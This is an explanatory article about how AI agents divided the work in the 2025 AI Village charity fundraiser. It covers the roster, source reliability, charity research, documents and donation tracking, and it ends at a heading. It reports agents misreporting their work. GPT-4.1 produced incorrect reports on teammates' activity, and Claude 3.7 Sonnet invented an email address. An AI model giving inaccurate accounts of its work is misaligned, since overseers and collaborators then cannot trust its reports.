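# How Claude, GPT and Gemini agents divided the work in the 2025 AI Village charity fundraiser

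## What was the AI Village fundraiser, and which models took part?

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals on the internet while anyone can watch. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop, operates a computer and sends chat messages. The village's first goal was a charity fundraiser, which ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025. Up to four agents at a time, running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had to choose a charity and collect donations for it. According to the campaign's closing appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme and $503 for Malaria Consortium's seasonal malaria prevention, a total of $1,984.

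The organisers are the staff of AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage. *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, its funding appeal of June 2025, says that AI Digest started in October 2023 and makes explainers and demonstrations to give people a feel for what current AI can do. The staff at the time were Adam Binksmith, the director; Zak Miller, who led the village; and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who wrote about it. The names Adam and Zak appear in the agents' chat, often with a question or an instruction.

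The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI and a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming it all. The organisers tried the format with four agents and a single common goal. The common goal matters more to the division of labour than the smaller number of agents, because agents with separate goals have little work to share.

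AI Digest's timeline of the village gives that goal as "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". Only the word "collaboratively" concerns how the agents should work together. The organisers appointed no leader and assigned no roles.

The organisers wanted to find out how well the agents could do at the task, not to demonstrate efficient fundraising. They explained this in the comments under *Season recap of the village*, the version of the recap that Tekofsky published on the forum LessWrong on 27 May 2025. There they put the running costs at about $3,700 a month, well above what the agents raised.

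### How an agent worked in 2025

Binksmith has explained how the system works at least twice, in a mid-2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*The AI Village*) and in a June 2026 Q&A. The organisers rebuilt parts of the system in between, so the interview is the better guide to the fundraiser where the two accounts differ.

The basic loop stayed the same. The village's server sends the model a prompt describing its situation and tools, along with its saved notes, the latest chat messages and its own recent actions. The model replies by picking one tool, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text or sending a chat message. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that the server then carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot of the agent's screen and sends it back in a new prompt, so the model can pick its next action. A run of these actions on the agent's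 computer makes up one computer session. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 30 actions per session, and GPT-4o about 14.

Each agent had its own computer, a Linux virtual machine on a rented server, and a Google account for email and documents. The agents could run typed commands and install software, though they spent most of their time in a web browser. They couldn't open a document saved on another agent's machine until somebody put it online, but for weeks they assumed they were all using the same computer.

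The models' tools also differed slightly. Claude models could usually locate a button from a screenshot, but older models from other companies often clicked beside it. The organisers therefore gave the non-Claude models an extra function that returns the coordinates of any on-screen item the model specifies. Binksmith mentioned this function in mid-2025 but did not say when it was added, so it is unclear how much of the fundraiser had passed before the other models had it. Some differences in which models finished which tasks may be due to how accurately they could click.

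The agents talked in a group chat, where members of the public watching the stream could also write freely until the organisers closed it to them in August 2025. The agents could also email strangers and post on websites without asking permission. The tool that now requires them to get approval for unsolicited emails dates from April 2026, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*.

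Memory was the weakest part. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so an agent needs some way to retain information about its past. In the version Binksmith described to Cognitive Revolution, an agent could add a line to its notes after each chat message or computer session, and the same model rewrote the notes in shorter form when they grew too long. (Today's agents do this in larger batches, about every 40 actions.) Anything the rewrite leaves out is missing from the agent's later prompts, possibly including the fact that it has a particular job. Binksmith says that later in the village, agents occasionally dropped the note that they had a Twitter account and never tweeted again. An agent therefore remembers its role only while the role is in its notes, unless another agent or a viewer brings it up.

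The village ran for about two hours a day, or roughly 60 hours over the whole campaign.

### The roster

Seven models took part, with no more than four at once. The organisers replaced agents as more capable models came out. The dates below come from AI Digest's timeline and its agent profile pages. Day 1 is 2 April.

| Agent | Developer | Joined | Left | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2 April (Day 1) | Stayed throughout | – |
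| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2 April (Day 1) | 24 April (Day 23) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2 April (Day 1) | 15 April (Day 14) | GPT-4.1 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2 April (Day 1) | 16 April (Day 15) | o3 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 15 April (Day 14) | Stayed to the end | – |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April (Day 15) | Stayed to the end | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24 April (Day 23) | Stayed to the end | – |

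The team changed three times, twice within two days. One combination, the two Claudes with GPT-4.1 and o1, existed only on 15 April, and o1's last saved notes list exactly those four. Gemini was present for the final 16 of the 38 calendar days. The charities, donation pages and Twitter account were already in place when it joined, which matters when comparing its contribution with that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

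When a viewer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it would like an upgrade to Claude 3.7, it answered, "I'm comfortable continuing as Claude 3.5 Sonnet." The organisers later replaced it with Gemini. AI Digest's profile of the model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives its joining date as 27 January 2025, about nine weeks before the village opened. That date cannot be right for the fundraiser, since Tekofsky names the model among the original four.

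The sources count days differently. Tekofsky writes that GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o "on the 12th day", while AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* puts the new model's arrival on Day 14. Both mean 15 April, the 14th calendar day counting from 2 April. The village did not run every day, and GPT-4o had been active on only 12 of those days. The days when the village did not run also explain why the recap describes a campaign of 38 calendar days as "30 days" long.

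Weekends don't fully explain the gap, although the village now runs only on weekdays. The period from 2 to 15 April had only ten weekdays, so some of GPT-4o's 12 active days must have fallen on a weekend. This fits the launch post from the first week, *Introducing the AI Village*, in which Binksmith promised a daily show. The village seems to have switched to weekdays around the middle of April.

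Tekofsky also changes how she counts days partway through. Her "12th" and "13th" days are running days, but the "23rd day", when Gemini arrived, is a calendar day; Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been active on only 19 days when it left. Sources also differ by a day on when the village started. Binksmith's 2026 answers give 1 April, while the timeline, the profiles and AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* all give 2 April. The day numbers in the roster follow the timeline, which counts calendar days from 2 April.

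### The records, and how far to trust them

The transcript is the fullest record. Anyone can replay the run on the village's website, and AI Digest gives researchers the complete data on request. Most written accounts summarize that material, and their quality varies widely.

Tekofsky's recap is the best of them on who did what. She worked on the project and published within three weeks of the campaign's end. However, the recap is only partly an eyewitness account. The organisers had around 60 hours of footage on five channels, one for each agent's screen and one for the chat, and they drew their general findings from software-generated summaries of it. The recap also gives each agent a character ("The Champ", "The Artist"), which can make a loose tendency look like a fixed role.

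The activity counts on the profile pages are more mechanical and, for what they measure, more dependable. Only three agents spent their whole stay inside the fundraiser, so only their totals describe it cleanly:

| Agent | Days active | Hours | Chat messages | Computer sessions | Computer actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 237 | 143 | 1,966 |
| o1 | 13 | 30 | 355 | 141 | 2,251 |
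| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 42 | 564 | 207 | 6,245 |

GPT-4o's low hours fit Binksmith's report in the first week that the model kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours just as the day's run began. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about twice as many actions per hour as o1. This rate measures how busy an agent is, and repeatedly clicking the wrong button raises it.

For the other four agents, the totals are nearly useless because they include activity after the campaign. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* counts 12,325 messages up to February 2026, and GPT-4.1's figures include nearly two weeks after the campaign closed. The profiles also count delegations, which are requests from one agent to another to do a task, but the agents that left early have too few to support any conclusions. AI Digest's *o1* lists one request made and one received, and GPT-4o has none.

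The final versions of the agents' own notes appear on the profiles. They show what an agent was working from, but they are poor evidence of what was true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes of 23 April put the combined total at $1,678, but the amounts they list for the two charities, $1,451 and $253.17, add up to $1,704.17. They also list three supporters for Malaria Consortium in one place and four donors in another. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the village for a long time, thinks repeated compression causes much of the trouble. Kozobarich argues in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after enough rewrites only the conclusion survives, and the agent treats it as settled. In the 2026 charity campaign, the agents spent weeks trying to beat a 2025 total of $232, until Binksmith told them the real figure was $1,984.

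Each agent's profile includes a "story" of its time in the village, written by a Claude model and marked as possibly inaccurate. These stories are the most readable source but also the least reliable, and at least two contain errors. According to the story in AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, the model "soldiered on through Day 190", which was 8 October 2025, but the top of the same page shows that GPT-4o left on Day 14. In the story about o1, the model retires "by Day 10", though its log contains computer sessions on 15 April, which was Day 14.

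Accounts differ on what o3 did in the fundraiser. AI Digest's *o3* describes the agent as the village's infrastructure specialist "from the very start", building trackers, forms and websites. Tekofsky, writing only about the fundraiser, says o3 mostly made images. Tekofsky is a much better source on o3's part in the campaign, because *o3* covers a stay of more than seven months and seems to project the agent's later habits back onto the fundraiser, which took up the first three and a half weeks.

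## How did the agents settle who would do what?

The agents mostly chose their own tasks. An agent would say in the group chat what it was going to do and then start, and the others seldom asked it to do something else. They made one explicit plan, which split the social media platforms among them. Some of the longest-lasting roles came about because one agent had created an account that the others could not easily use.

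### Announcing a task and starting it

Within minutes of receiving the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed a task by announcing that it would "create a document to compile information about potential charities", according to AI Digest's page on the model. The other agents could read this in the chat, but they might not keep it in their notes.

Taking on a task did not stop other agents from doing it too. In Binksmith's account of the first week, all the models searched for charities and wrote Google Docs, and o1 made a comparison spreadsheet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have made comparison spreadsheets too. Tekofsky reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to set up the first donation page on the fundraising site JustGiving at the same time, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded.

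No agent was ever clearly responsible for the press release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept announcing that it had drafted the release and would now format it, o1 spent days trying to email it to newspapers, and Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with sending one out. There is no sign that the agents planned to split the job into drafting and sending.

Announcements are also weak evidence that an agent did the work. GPT-4.1 took on tasks, including creating a Twitter account, and then dropped them. According to the notes to AI Digest's dataset, agents misreport what happened, especially older ones, and researchers should check what an agent says against the screenshots.

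o1 tried a more deliberate arrangement. In a message that AI Digest quotes without a date, it was waiting for both Claudes to finish some research "so I can integrate their findings and finalize our approach". The research was on Zeffy, a donation platform, and on calls to action, the lines in an appeal that ask the reader to give. This is the best example of the agents cutting one job into parts, with two researchers and an editor. The message does not reveal who proposed the arrangement, and according to the machine-written summary on the same page o1 never finished its part.

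o1 also wrote an assessment of its teammates, which could have been a basis for matching tasks to abilities. The surviving excerpt is on AI Digest's page about GPT-4o. It praises "deep reasoning capabilities" and lists among the weaknesses that the agent "tends to pause or 'hang' during long tasks". The weakness is accurate, since GPT-4o did keep pausing itself. The praise is odd, because Binksmith had called GPT-4o the least capable of the four. The excerpt comes from another machine-written summary, which may have attached some of o1's remarks to the wrong agent. In any case, no account of the campaign describes the agents reassigning work because of it.

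### Accounts that fixed an owner

Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the Twitter account in the first week and kept the job of tweeting for the rest of the campaign. Other agents helped in small ways. GPT-4o's last computer sessions, on 14 April, had titles such as "Monitor Twitter AMA and respond" (an AMA, or "ask me anything", is a public question session).

The agents worked on separate computers, so sharing a login took more than sharing a password. When o1 tried to log in to Twitter as "@monadguy", Twitter flagged the attempt as suspicious, asked for a code by text message or a backup code, and blocked it. AI Digest does not explain whose account that was, but an agent trying to take over a teammate's account could have met the same check.

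The donation pages also had a named holder. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* names "Claude Sonnet" as the fundraiser, although the text below it introduces "the Agent Village team of AI agents". Anyone could read the total on such a page without logging in, and more than one agent tracked it. GPT-4o checked the totals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened three sessions within 15 minutes to verify donations on its last full day. Work tended to stay with one agent only when it needed a login, which helps explain why the agents duplicated the donation tracking.

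The agents that joined later found the main accounts already taken. o3 mostly made images for the others to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro focused on search and file sharing, according to AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*. Tekofsky describes Gemini using the file-sharing service LimeWire to get other agents a banner image when their usual methods kept failing. GPT-4.1 wrote documents that mostly went unused. An agent could start any of these supporting jobs without a teammate's login.

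At least once, an agent claimed exclusive control of some work. AI Digest reports that on Day 34, o3 had marked some Gmail drafts as "LOCKED", and GPT-4.1 stopped its review because o3 "currently retains exclusive control". GPT-4.1 then posted nearly the same message more than 40 times in half an hour. The agents did not work out until Day 35 that they had separate computers, so GPT-4.1 may have been waiting for access to drafts that were not on its own computer or in its own mailbox.

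### The plan to split the platforms

Tekofsky describes only one explicit plan for dividing work, in which the agents tried to split social media among themselves. The only assignment she names is o1's as "Reddit ambassador", which meant building up a record of comments before posting about the fundraiser. She does not date the plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been tweeting since the first week, so for Twitter the plan can have done little more than confirm the existing arrangement.

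Splitting by platform made sense for these agents because each platform needs its own account, and an agent can write posts for one without waiting for a file from a teammate. The split also left each platform dependent on a single agent. When Reddit suspended o1 as a bot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported the suspension to the village's help address, which was useful but did not restore the account.

Tekofsky writes in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that o3 tried Reddit after replacing o1 and was banned, as o1 had been. It is unclear whether o3 was knowingly taking over o1's assignment. By her account, almost no agent kept up a working social media campaign except Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Twitter, so at most one of the plan's roles lasted, and Claude already had that role before the plan.

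### How often did agents give each other tasks?

o1 made one recorded delegation and received one, while GPT-4o made and received none. This suggests that during the first two weeks, agents took on nearly all the work without another agent directly asking them to.

The pages for o1 and GPT-4o share a chart that compares seven models, the same seven that took part in the fundraiser. It gives a delegation rate for each, along with its chat messages per hour:

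| Agent | Delegations per hour (made minus received) | Chat messages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.1 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.2 | 37.8 |

By this measure, o3 directed others the most and GPT-4.1 was directed the most. AI Digest does not say that the rate is requests made minus requests received, but the figures on GPT-4.1's page fit that reading. GPT-4.1 made 6 requests and received 24 in 64 hours, a difference of −18, or about −0.3 per hour, which matches the rate shown.

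The seven-model chart probably covers only the fundraiser. It extends beyond o1's own stay, because it includes Gemini, which arrived eight days after o1 left. But it leaves out every model that joined later, so it doesn't cover the village's whole history. The chart on GPT-4.1's page has nine models, including Claude Opus 4, which by AI Digest's timeline joined on 23 May, the day after GPT-4.1 left. The village was then partway through its next big goal, a story event, which GPT-4.1 had worked on. The charts therefore seem to cover every goal an agent took part in, from the start of the goal to its end, which for o1 and GPT-4o means only the fundraiser.

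The chat rates also support this. GPT-4.1 posted 46.1 messages an hour over its whole stay but 37.8 in the seven-model chart, so the chart must leave out part of that stay. The exact end date is still unclear, because the same seven models would appear if the period ran a few days past 9 May.

These rates are based on small numbers of requests. If o3 ran for about two hours on each of the campaign's remaining 18 weekdays, a rate of +0.4 an hour means it made only about 14 more requests than it received. A few misclassified requests would noticeably change the rates.

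AI Digest does not explain how it decides that a message is a delegation, and the quotations above give some reason to doubt its counts. o1 was waiting for research from two agents, but its page shows that it made only one request. Either the Claudes had volunteered for at least part of that research or the count left out a request. On 15 April o1 also ran a session titled "Fix GDrive sharing for GPT-4.1", which may have been in response to the one request it received. The written summary on GPT-4o's page says the model accepted supporting assignments "without complaint", although the count shows no agent giving it any. Those assignments could have come from people in the chat.

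AI Digest also estimates that GPT-4.1 agreed to 96% of the 24 requests it received and followed through on 75%. These figures include its time on the story event, and AI Digest does not define following through. Still, they suggest that getting an agent to agree was easier than getting the task done.

### Chat messages per 100 computer actions

Another way to compare the agents is by how many chat messages they sent for each action they took on their computers. An agent that mostly coordinates would presumably send more messages per action than one that mostly carries out tasks. The ratio can be calculated for only four agents, because the totals on the other three's profile pages cover too much time after the campaign.

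| Agent | Chat messages | Computer actions | Messages per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 564 | 6,245 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 237 | 1,966 | 12 |
| o1 | 355 | 2,251 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,948 | 3,496 | 84 |

GPT-4.1's figure also covers the period after the campaign, when it seems to have sent messages even more often. At 37.8 messages an hour for two hours on each of its 19 campaign weekdays, it would have sent about 1,400 messages during the campaign, roughly half its total. Its campaign actions are not available separately, but if it acted at its overall average pace of about 55 actions an hour, it sent about 69 messages per 100 actions during the campaign, still more than four times o1's ratio.

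GPT-4.1 spent its time differently from the three agents that left early. It opened 1.5 computer sessions an hour, compared with 4.7 for o1 and 7.9 for GPT-4o. That doesn't make it a coordinator, because it made few requests of other agents and received four times as many, and a good part of its chat was repeated status reports.

We can't infer a model's preferences from the ratio either. Tekofsky, in *The AI Village in Numbers*, attributes GPT-4.1's chattiness mostly to API speeds and scaffolding. The API is the connection through which the village's server queries a model, and the scaffolding is the software that runs the agent. A model that replies faster gets more turns in an hour, so it sends more messages if it spends those turns in the chat rather than on its computer.

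The differences among the other three agents are too small to support a claim about roles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest ratio, but each failed attempt to share a document added clicks and lowered the ratio further. Its profile gives a January joining date, so its totals may also include testing from before the village opened. GPT-4o's long pauses hardly affect its ratio, because a paused agent neither talks nor clicks.

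## Who researched the charities and wrote the documents?

All four original agents researched charities and chose Helen Keller International by the end of the first day. They added Malaria Consortium in the second week because of a payment problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have written the most internal documents, but other agents wrote plans and trackers too, often on the same subjects.

### How the agents chose Helen Keller International

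o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both turned to GiveWell, a US organisation that recommends charities by estimating how much good each donated dollar does. According to AI Digest, o1 went through GiveWell's top charities, calculated cost-effectiveness figures and reported that Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme "saves a life for about $3,500". Claude 3.7 Sonnet compiled figures on the impact of several charities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked into Helen Keller International's cost-effectiveness, though AI Digest does not name the source it used.

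Claude 3.7 Sonnet consulted a source other than GiveWell at least once. In a message that AI Digest quotes without a date, it cited a Forbes list with Feeding America, Good360 and St. Jude at the top. That list ranks charities by the private donations they receive, so a charity can lead it without saving more lives per dollar than the others. Claude had been researching "effective fundraising methods" in the same session, and may have wanted examples of successful fundraisers more than candidates for the campaign.

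GPT-4o preferred the World Wildlife Fund, saying it was "intrigued by their commitment to environmental conservation". That is a reason to care about the cause, but not an estimate of what a donation would achieve.

No account of the campaign describes a vote or names the agent that first proposed Helen Keller International, so it is unclear how the agents got from these searches to a decision. Binksmith writes that they chose it "after much deliberation", but Tekofsky puts the choice, the first JustGiving page and the Twitter account all on the first day. If that day ran for the usual two hours or so, they deliberated only briefly. GPT-4o may not have taken much part, and the others may never have talked it out of the World Wildlife Fund. According to AI Digest, GPT-4o spent hours that day trying to share a Google Doc, entering its teammates' email addresses one at a time, while the others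 moved on to choosing a charity.

The research shaped the campaign. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* gives $3,500 as the estimated cost of saving a life and sets the same amount as the goal, "enough to potentially save one child's life". The agents raised $1,481 for the charity, about 42% of that goal.

The agents' contribution to the comparison was modest. GiveWell had already done the difficult part, estimating how many deaths a programme prevents and at what cost. Once o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had accepted its method, they only had to pick from a short list of charities that GiveWell recommended.

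### Why they added Malaria Consortium

The agents probably chose Helen Keller International first and added Malaria Consortium between about 9 and 14 April (Days 8 to 13). Binksmith's launch post, written a week into the campaign, mentions only Helen Keller International and a single JustGiving page, though it may have left the second charity out. GPT-4o's last saved notes name both charities, and its last computer sessions were on 14 April. The notes also describe a presentation for that day's Twitter question session, with material on malaria as well as vitamin A deficiency. The one-line summary in AI Digest's timeline lists both charities as the agents' choice, which could suggest that they picked the two together.

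The agents looked for a second charity because restrictions on cross-border donations prevented EU supporters from giving to the first campaign. They wrote on the second JustGiving page that they had created it "specifically to accommodate our EU supporters". They justified their choice with the argument from their earlier research, that GiveWell rated the charity's seasonal malaria programme as highly cost-effective, also at about $3,500 per life saved.

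o1 seems to have treated the new page as a payment option. When it tried to email the press release to the Swiss news outlet Blick, the subject line named only Helen Keller International, and o1 described the text as covering "the alternate EU/UK donation option". Donors did not keep to that purpose very strictly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes of 23 April list four donations to Malaria Consortium, of which two were in pounds, one in euros and one in US dollars.

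By the final day, the agents presented the two charities as equals. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* calls both "highly effective" and gives each a $3,500 goal, without mentioning the EU donors. The combined $7,000 goal was in o1's notes by 15 April. GPT-4o's notes listed both charities but still had a goal of $3,500. Either the agents raised the goal around the time GPT-4o left, or its notes were out of date.

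### What each agent wrote

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about almost every part of the campaign. By Day 8, according to AI Digest, it had produced strategic action plans, donor tracking systems, social media schedules, plans for the question session and reassessments of the goal. The machine-written story on its profile gives its total as about 73 Google Docs. That would be nearly four per active day, or more than one for every three computer sessions, which is possible. But the figure deserves little trust, because the same story includes a joke that the agent made 47,000 documents and lists $400 in donations for it, while the agent's own notes give the total as $1,678.

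GPT-4o's main piece of writing was a plan for rewarding donors. The agents would give social media shout-outs once the campaign reached $500, send personalised emails at $1,000 and hold virtual meet-and-greets at $2,500. According to GPT-4o's notes, the plan went into a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that looks for ways to do the most good.

This was one of the few planning documents that made a promise to the public, and the agents seem to have forgotten it. GPT-4o, which wrote it, left before the first reward was due, on 15 April, when o1 recorded a total of $400. The campaign later passed both $500 and $1,000, but no account mentions a shout-out or an email sent under the scheme. The agents might not have been able to send the emails anyway. Tekofsky describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafting a thank-you email to donors and then inventing an address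 to send it to. On the last day the campaign was $516 short of the meet-and-greet. The final appeal could have used this to attract donations, but it doesn't mention it.

GPT-4.1 wrote far more than GPT-4o, but its documents mostly went unused. According to Tekofsky, it also produced incorrect reports on what other agents were doing. These reports were potentially worse than the unused documents, because a teammate that believed one could repeat finished work or skip unfinished work. AI Digest also reports that GPT-4.1 extracted donors' comments and updated spreadsheets during the fundraiser.

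Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same tendency, even though it was the team's most effective fundraiser. According to AI Digest, when someone asked it to update Twitter, it would spend three computer sessions documenting its plans before it posted. It would also report its research, report that it had done so, and then summarise the report. Unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it usually posted in the end.

o3's part in the writing is harder to pin down. AI Digest credits it with setting up a donation tracker spreadsheet, in a profile that is unreliable about the fundraiser, but a separate account of the day after the campaign also has o3 managing access to a tracker. By then Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made donor trackers of its own.

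### Did the agents divide this work?

The agents mostly duplicated each other's research when choosing a charity. Parallel research can catch mistakes if the researchers use different sources and compare their answers, but here two agents both repeated GiveWell's estimate without checking it. The duplication took little extra time, though, since the agents finished choosing within a day.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably both planned social media posts, rather than one planning and the other carrying out the plan. The later documents include social media schedules by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but there is no sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used them. Of the two, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted, and it wrote its own plans before posting.

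Preparations for the Twitter question session are a better candidate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote session plans and worked on a document of questions and answers, GPT-4o's notes describe a presentation that the team shared for review, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hosted the session. The host could have used this material, but nobody has documented whether it used the plans or the presentation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done at least some of its work on the questions and answers after the event.

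The clearest case of divided writing came on 10 May, the day after the campaign closed. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* describes a final report in six sections:

| Agent | Sections of the final report |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Executive summary |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fundraising statistics; lessons learned |
| o3 | Timeline; technical challenges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recommendations for future projects |

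The agents reviewed one another's sections, revised them and finished the report. Gemini could not open the team's Google Drive, so it wrote its section in the chat. A report is easy to divide because each author can draft a section without waiting for the others, and they can share plain text in the chat when file sharing fails. Much of the campaign's work had neither advantage. For instance, only an agent that could log in to the Twitter account could post a tweet. The agents finished the report too late for it to bring in any donations.

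### Writing for donors and writing about the campaign

The agents' donation pages, tweets, forum posts and press release served the fundraiser directly, because potential donors could read them. Internal writing could also serve it by changing what the agents told donors or did for them. The charity research did this by supplying the $3,500 goal. Many of the other internal documents had no known effect outside the team.

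| Writing | Main authors | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Charity research and comparisons | o1, both Claudes | Informed the choice of charity and the goal |
| Donor rewards | GPT-4o | Included in a forum post |
| Material for the question session | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Prepared for a public event |
| Action plans, posting schedules, goal re-evaluations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None known |
| Later Google Docs | GPT-4.1 | Mostly unused, according to Tekofsky |
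| Final report | Four agents | Written after the campaign |

Tekofsky writes, without giving a figure for the hours, that the agents "often spent much of their time" on Google Docs, progress trackers and insight reports, enough that the organisers urged them to do something else. The profiles of the three agents that left early suggest that the problem was not constant. They list the titles of each agent's last five computer sessions, and none of the 15 titles describes writing a plan. All five of GPT-4o's were about the question session, four of o1's were about contact with the press or replies to its emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were about checking donations and sharing links. However, these are only 15 of the 491 sessions the three agents ran, and they all come from the end of each agent's stay.

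Despite this internal checking and reporting, the public writing still contained mistakes. The final appeal, on the last day of the campaign, gives the cost of vitamin A supplements as about $1 per child per year, but then states that $100 can protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency. At $1 each it would be 100 children, so the error undersold the charity. Dividing $100 by $1.50, the appeal's price for one cycle of malaria treatment, gives 67, so the author probably mixed up the two programmes.

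Tekofsky says the agents wrote so much for themselves because they prioritised poorly, and adds that they often did not know which actions would help. Kozobarich, writing about the village's later goals, argues that agents with an open-ended goal have to invent their own signs that work is finished, and often pick the wrong ones. A completed document is an easy sign to produce. Her explanation only partly fits the fundraiser, because the agents had an outside measure of success, the donation total, which they checked constantly. But the total changed too slowly to guide their daily work. It rose from about $300 after the first week to only $400 by 15 April, so an agent could spend a whole day on outreach and see no change.

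Writing documents was also easier than most kinds of outreach, because an agent could create a Google Doc without passing a test for bots or persuading a stranger to reply. More capable models have not clearly stopped favoring such work over outreach. In the 2026 fundraiser, according to Kozobarich, the agents put more effort into showing that their donation links were genuine than into reaching potential donors. AI Digest describes GPT-5.4 repeatedly searching the village's history during the same campaign and calls this a new type of busy work.

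## Who set up the donation pages and tracked the money?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the first donation page, which brought in about three-quarters of the money. Much of the other work on payments was redundant or failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to create the same page at the same time, GPT-4o spent days on cryptocurrency wallets, and at least four agents tracked donations that JustGiving was already adding up.

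### The first page and the robot check

On the first day, both Claudes tried to open a JustGiving page for Helen Keller International. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got as far as a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out automated programs, in this case a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot". Viewers urged it to tick the box and told it the decision was its own, but it never got past the test.

Accounts differ on why Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't pass the test for human visitors. Tekofsky writes that the Claudes refused to tick the box, which would mean they chose not to pass as human. In the machine-written story on AI Digest's page about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent tries several times and concludes each time that it can't complete the test. Tekofsky is the more reliable source, but her account doesn't explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened its page if both Claudes refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may never have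 seen the box, since websites don't show these tests to every visitor, or a person may have ticked it. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it was better at the task.

The duplicated attempt did little harm. It might have been worse if both agents had succeeded, because the team would have had two pages for one charity, each showing only part of the total.

JustGiving suited the agents because it collects donations for the charity, so they didn't need a bank account or a way to forward money. They didn't need the charity's permission either. JustGiving warns on the later Malaria Consortium page that the charity has not consented to the appeal or reviewed its text. Nobody seems to have checked the agents' claim on that page that "100% of your donation" goes directly to the charity, although JustGiving says there that charities pay it a small fee. A commenter on *Last Chance to Make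 a Difference!* advised readers to consider donating some other way and linked to a newspaper article about JustGiving's fees.

The first page is a personal appeal that begins "I'm raising money for Helen Keller International" and doesn't mention AI apart from the name "Claude Sonnet". This conflicts with the organisers' comment under *Season recap of the village* that the agents opened by saying they were agents wherever they interacted with humans, though the second page does open that way.

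The agent that made the first page probably also made the second, for EU supporters, but this is less clear. The pages' addresses number them 1 and 2 under the name "Claude Sonnet", which could mean either Claude. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet only with the first page, and o1's notes from about 15 April mark the second "EU donors" without naming its creator.

### GPT-4o's cryptocurrency wallets

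GPT-4o worked on a different way to donate. According to AI Digest, it spent days trying to set up Phantom, a wallet program for holding and sending cryptocurrency, but kept getting stuck on the screen for creating a PIN. It then switched to another wallet, MetaMask, and reported installing it. There is no sign that anyone donated through either wallet.

Even with a working wallet, donors would have had to send their money to the agents and trust them to pass it on to a charity. The final appeal offered a more practical option, which was to donate in any of more than 40 cryptocurrencies through The Giving Block, a service that processes such donations for charities. It is unclear who found this option or whether it had anything to do with the work of GPT-4o, which had left more than three weeks earlier.

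### Tracking donations and thanking donors

Tekofsky lists tracking the donation total among the agents' joint tasks, but adds that they duplicated the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.1 all did some of the tracking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the donations repeatedly on 23 April, its last full day, but its records were still inconsistent. The amounts in its notes for the two charities add up to $1,704, about $26 more than its combined total of $1,678. A £20 donation to Malaria Consortium, worth about $26 at the time, probably explains the difference, and also why the notes count three supporters for that charity in one place and four in another. The agent seems to have added the donation to its list and to the charity's total, but not to the combined total or the first count of supporters. If so, $1,704 is the better figure.

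Tracking could have been more useful if it had helped the agents thank donors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet meant its thank-you email to an invented address to encourage follow-up donations. Tekofsky reports that a human had to point out that the address wasn't real, so debugging could not get the email delivered. The agent had never considered whether it could reach the donors.

Its teammates' records would not have helped much, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of donors to Malaria Consortium includes names, amounts and messages but no email addresses. Two of the four names, ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, follow the same pattern as viewers' names in the village chat, such as GrandPorpoise. Those donors were probably viewers, so the agents could have thanked them in the chat.

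Later agents were better at finding addresses, which led to a different problem, unwanted email to real people. In December 2025, an email in the name of the village's Claude Opus 4.5 thanked a man for his contributions to computing. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the recipient did not appreciate it.

### When the money arrived

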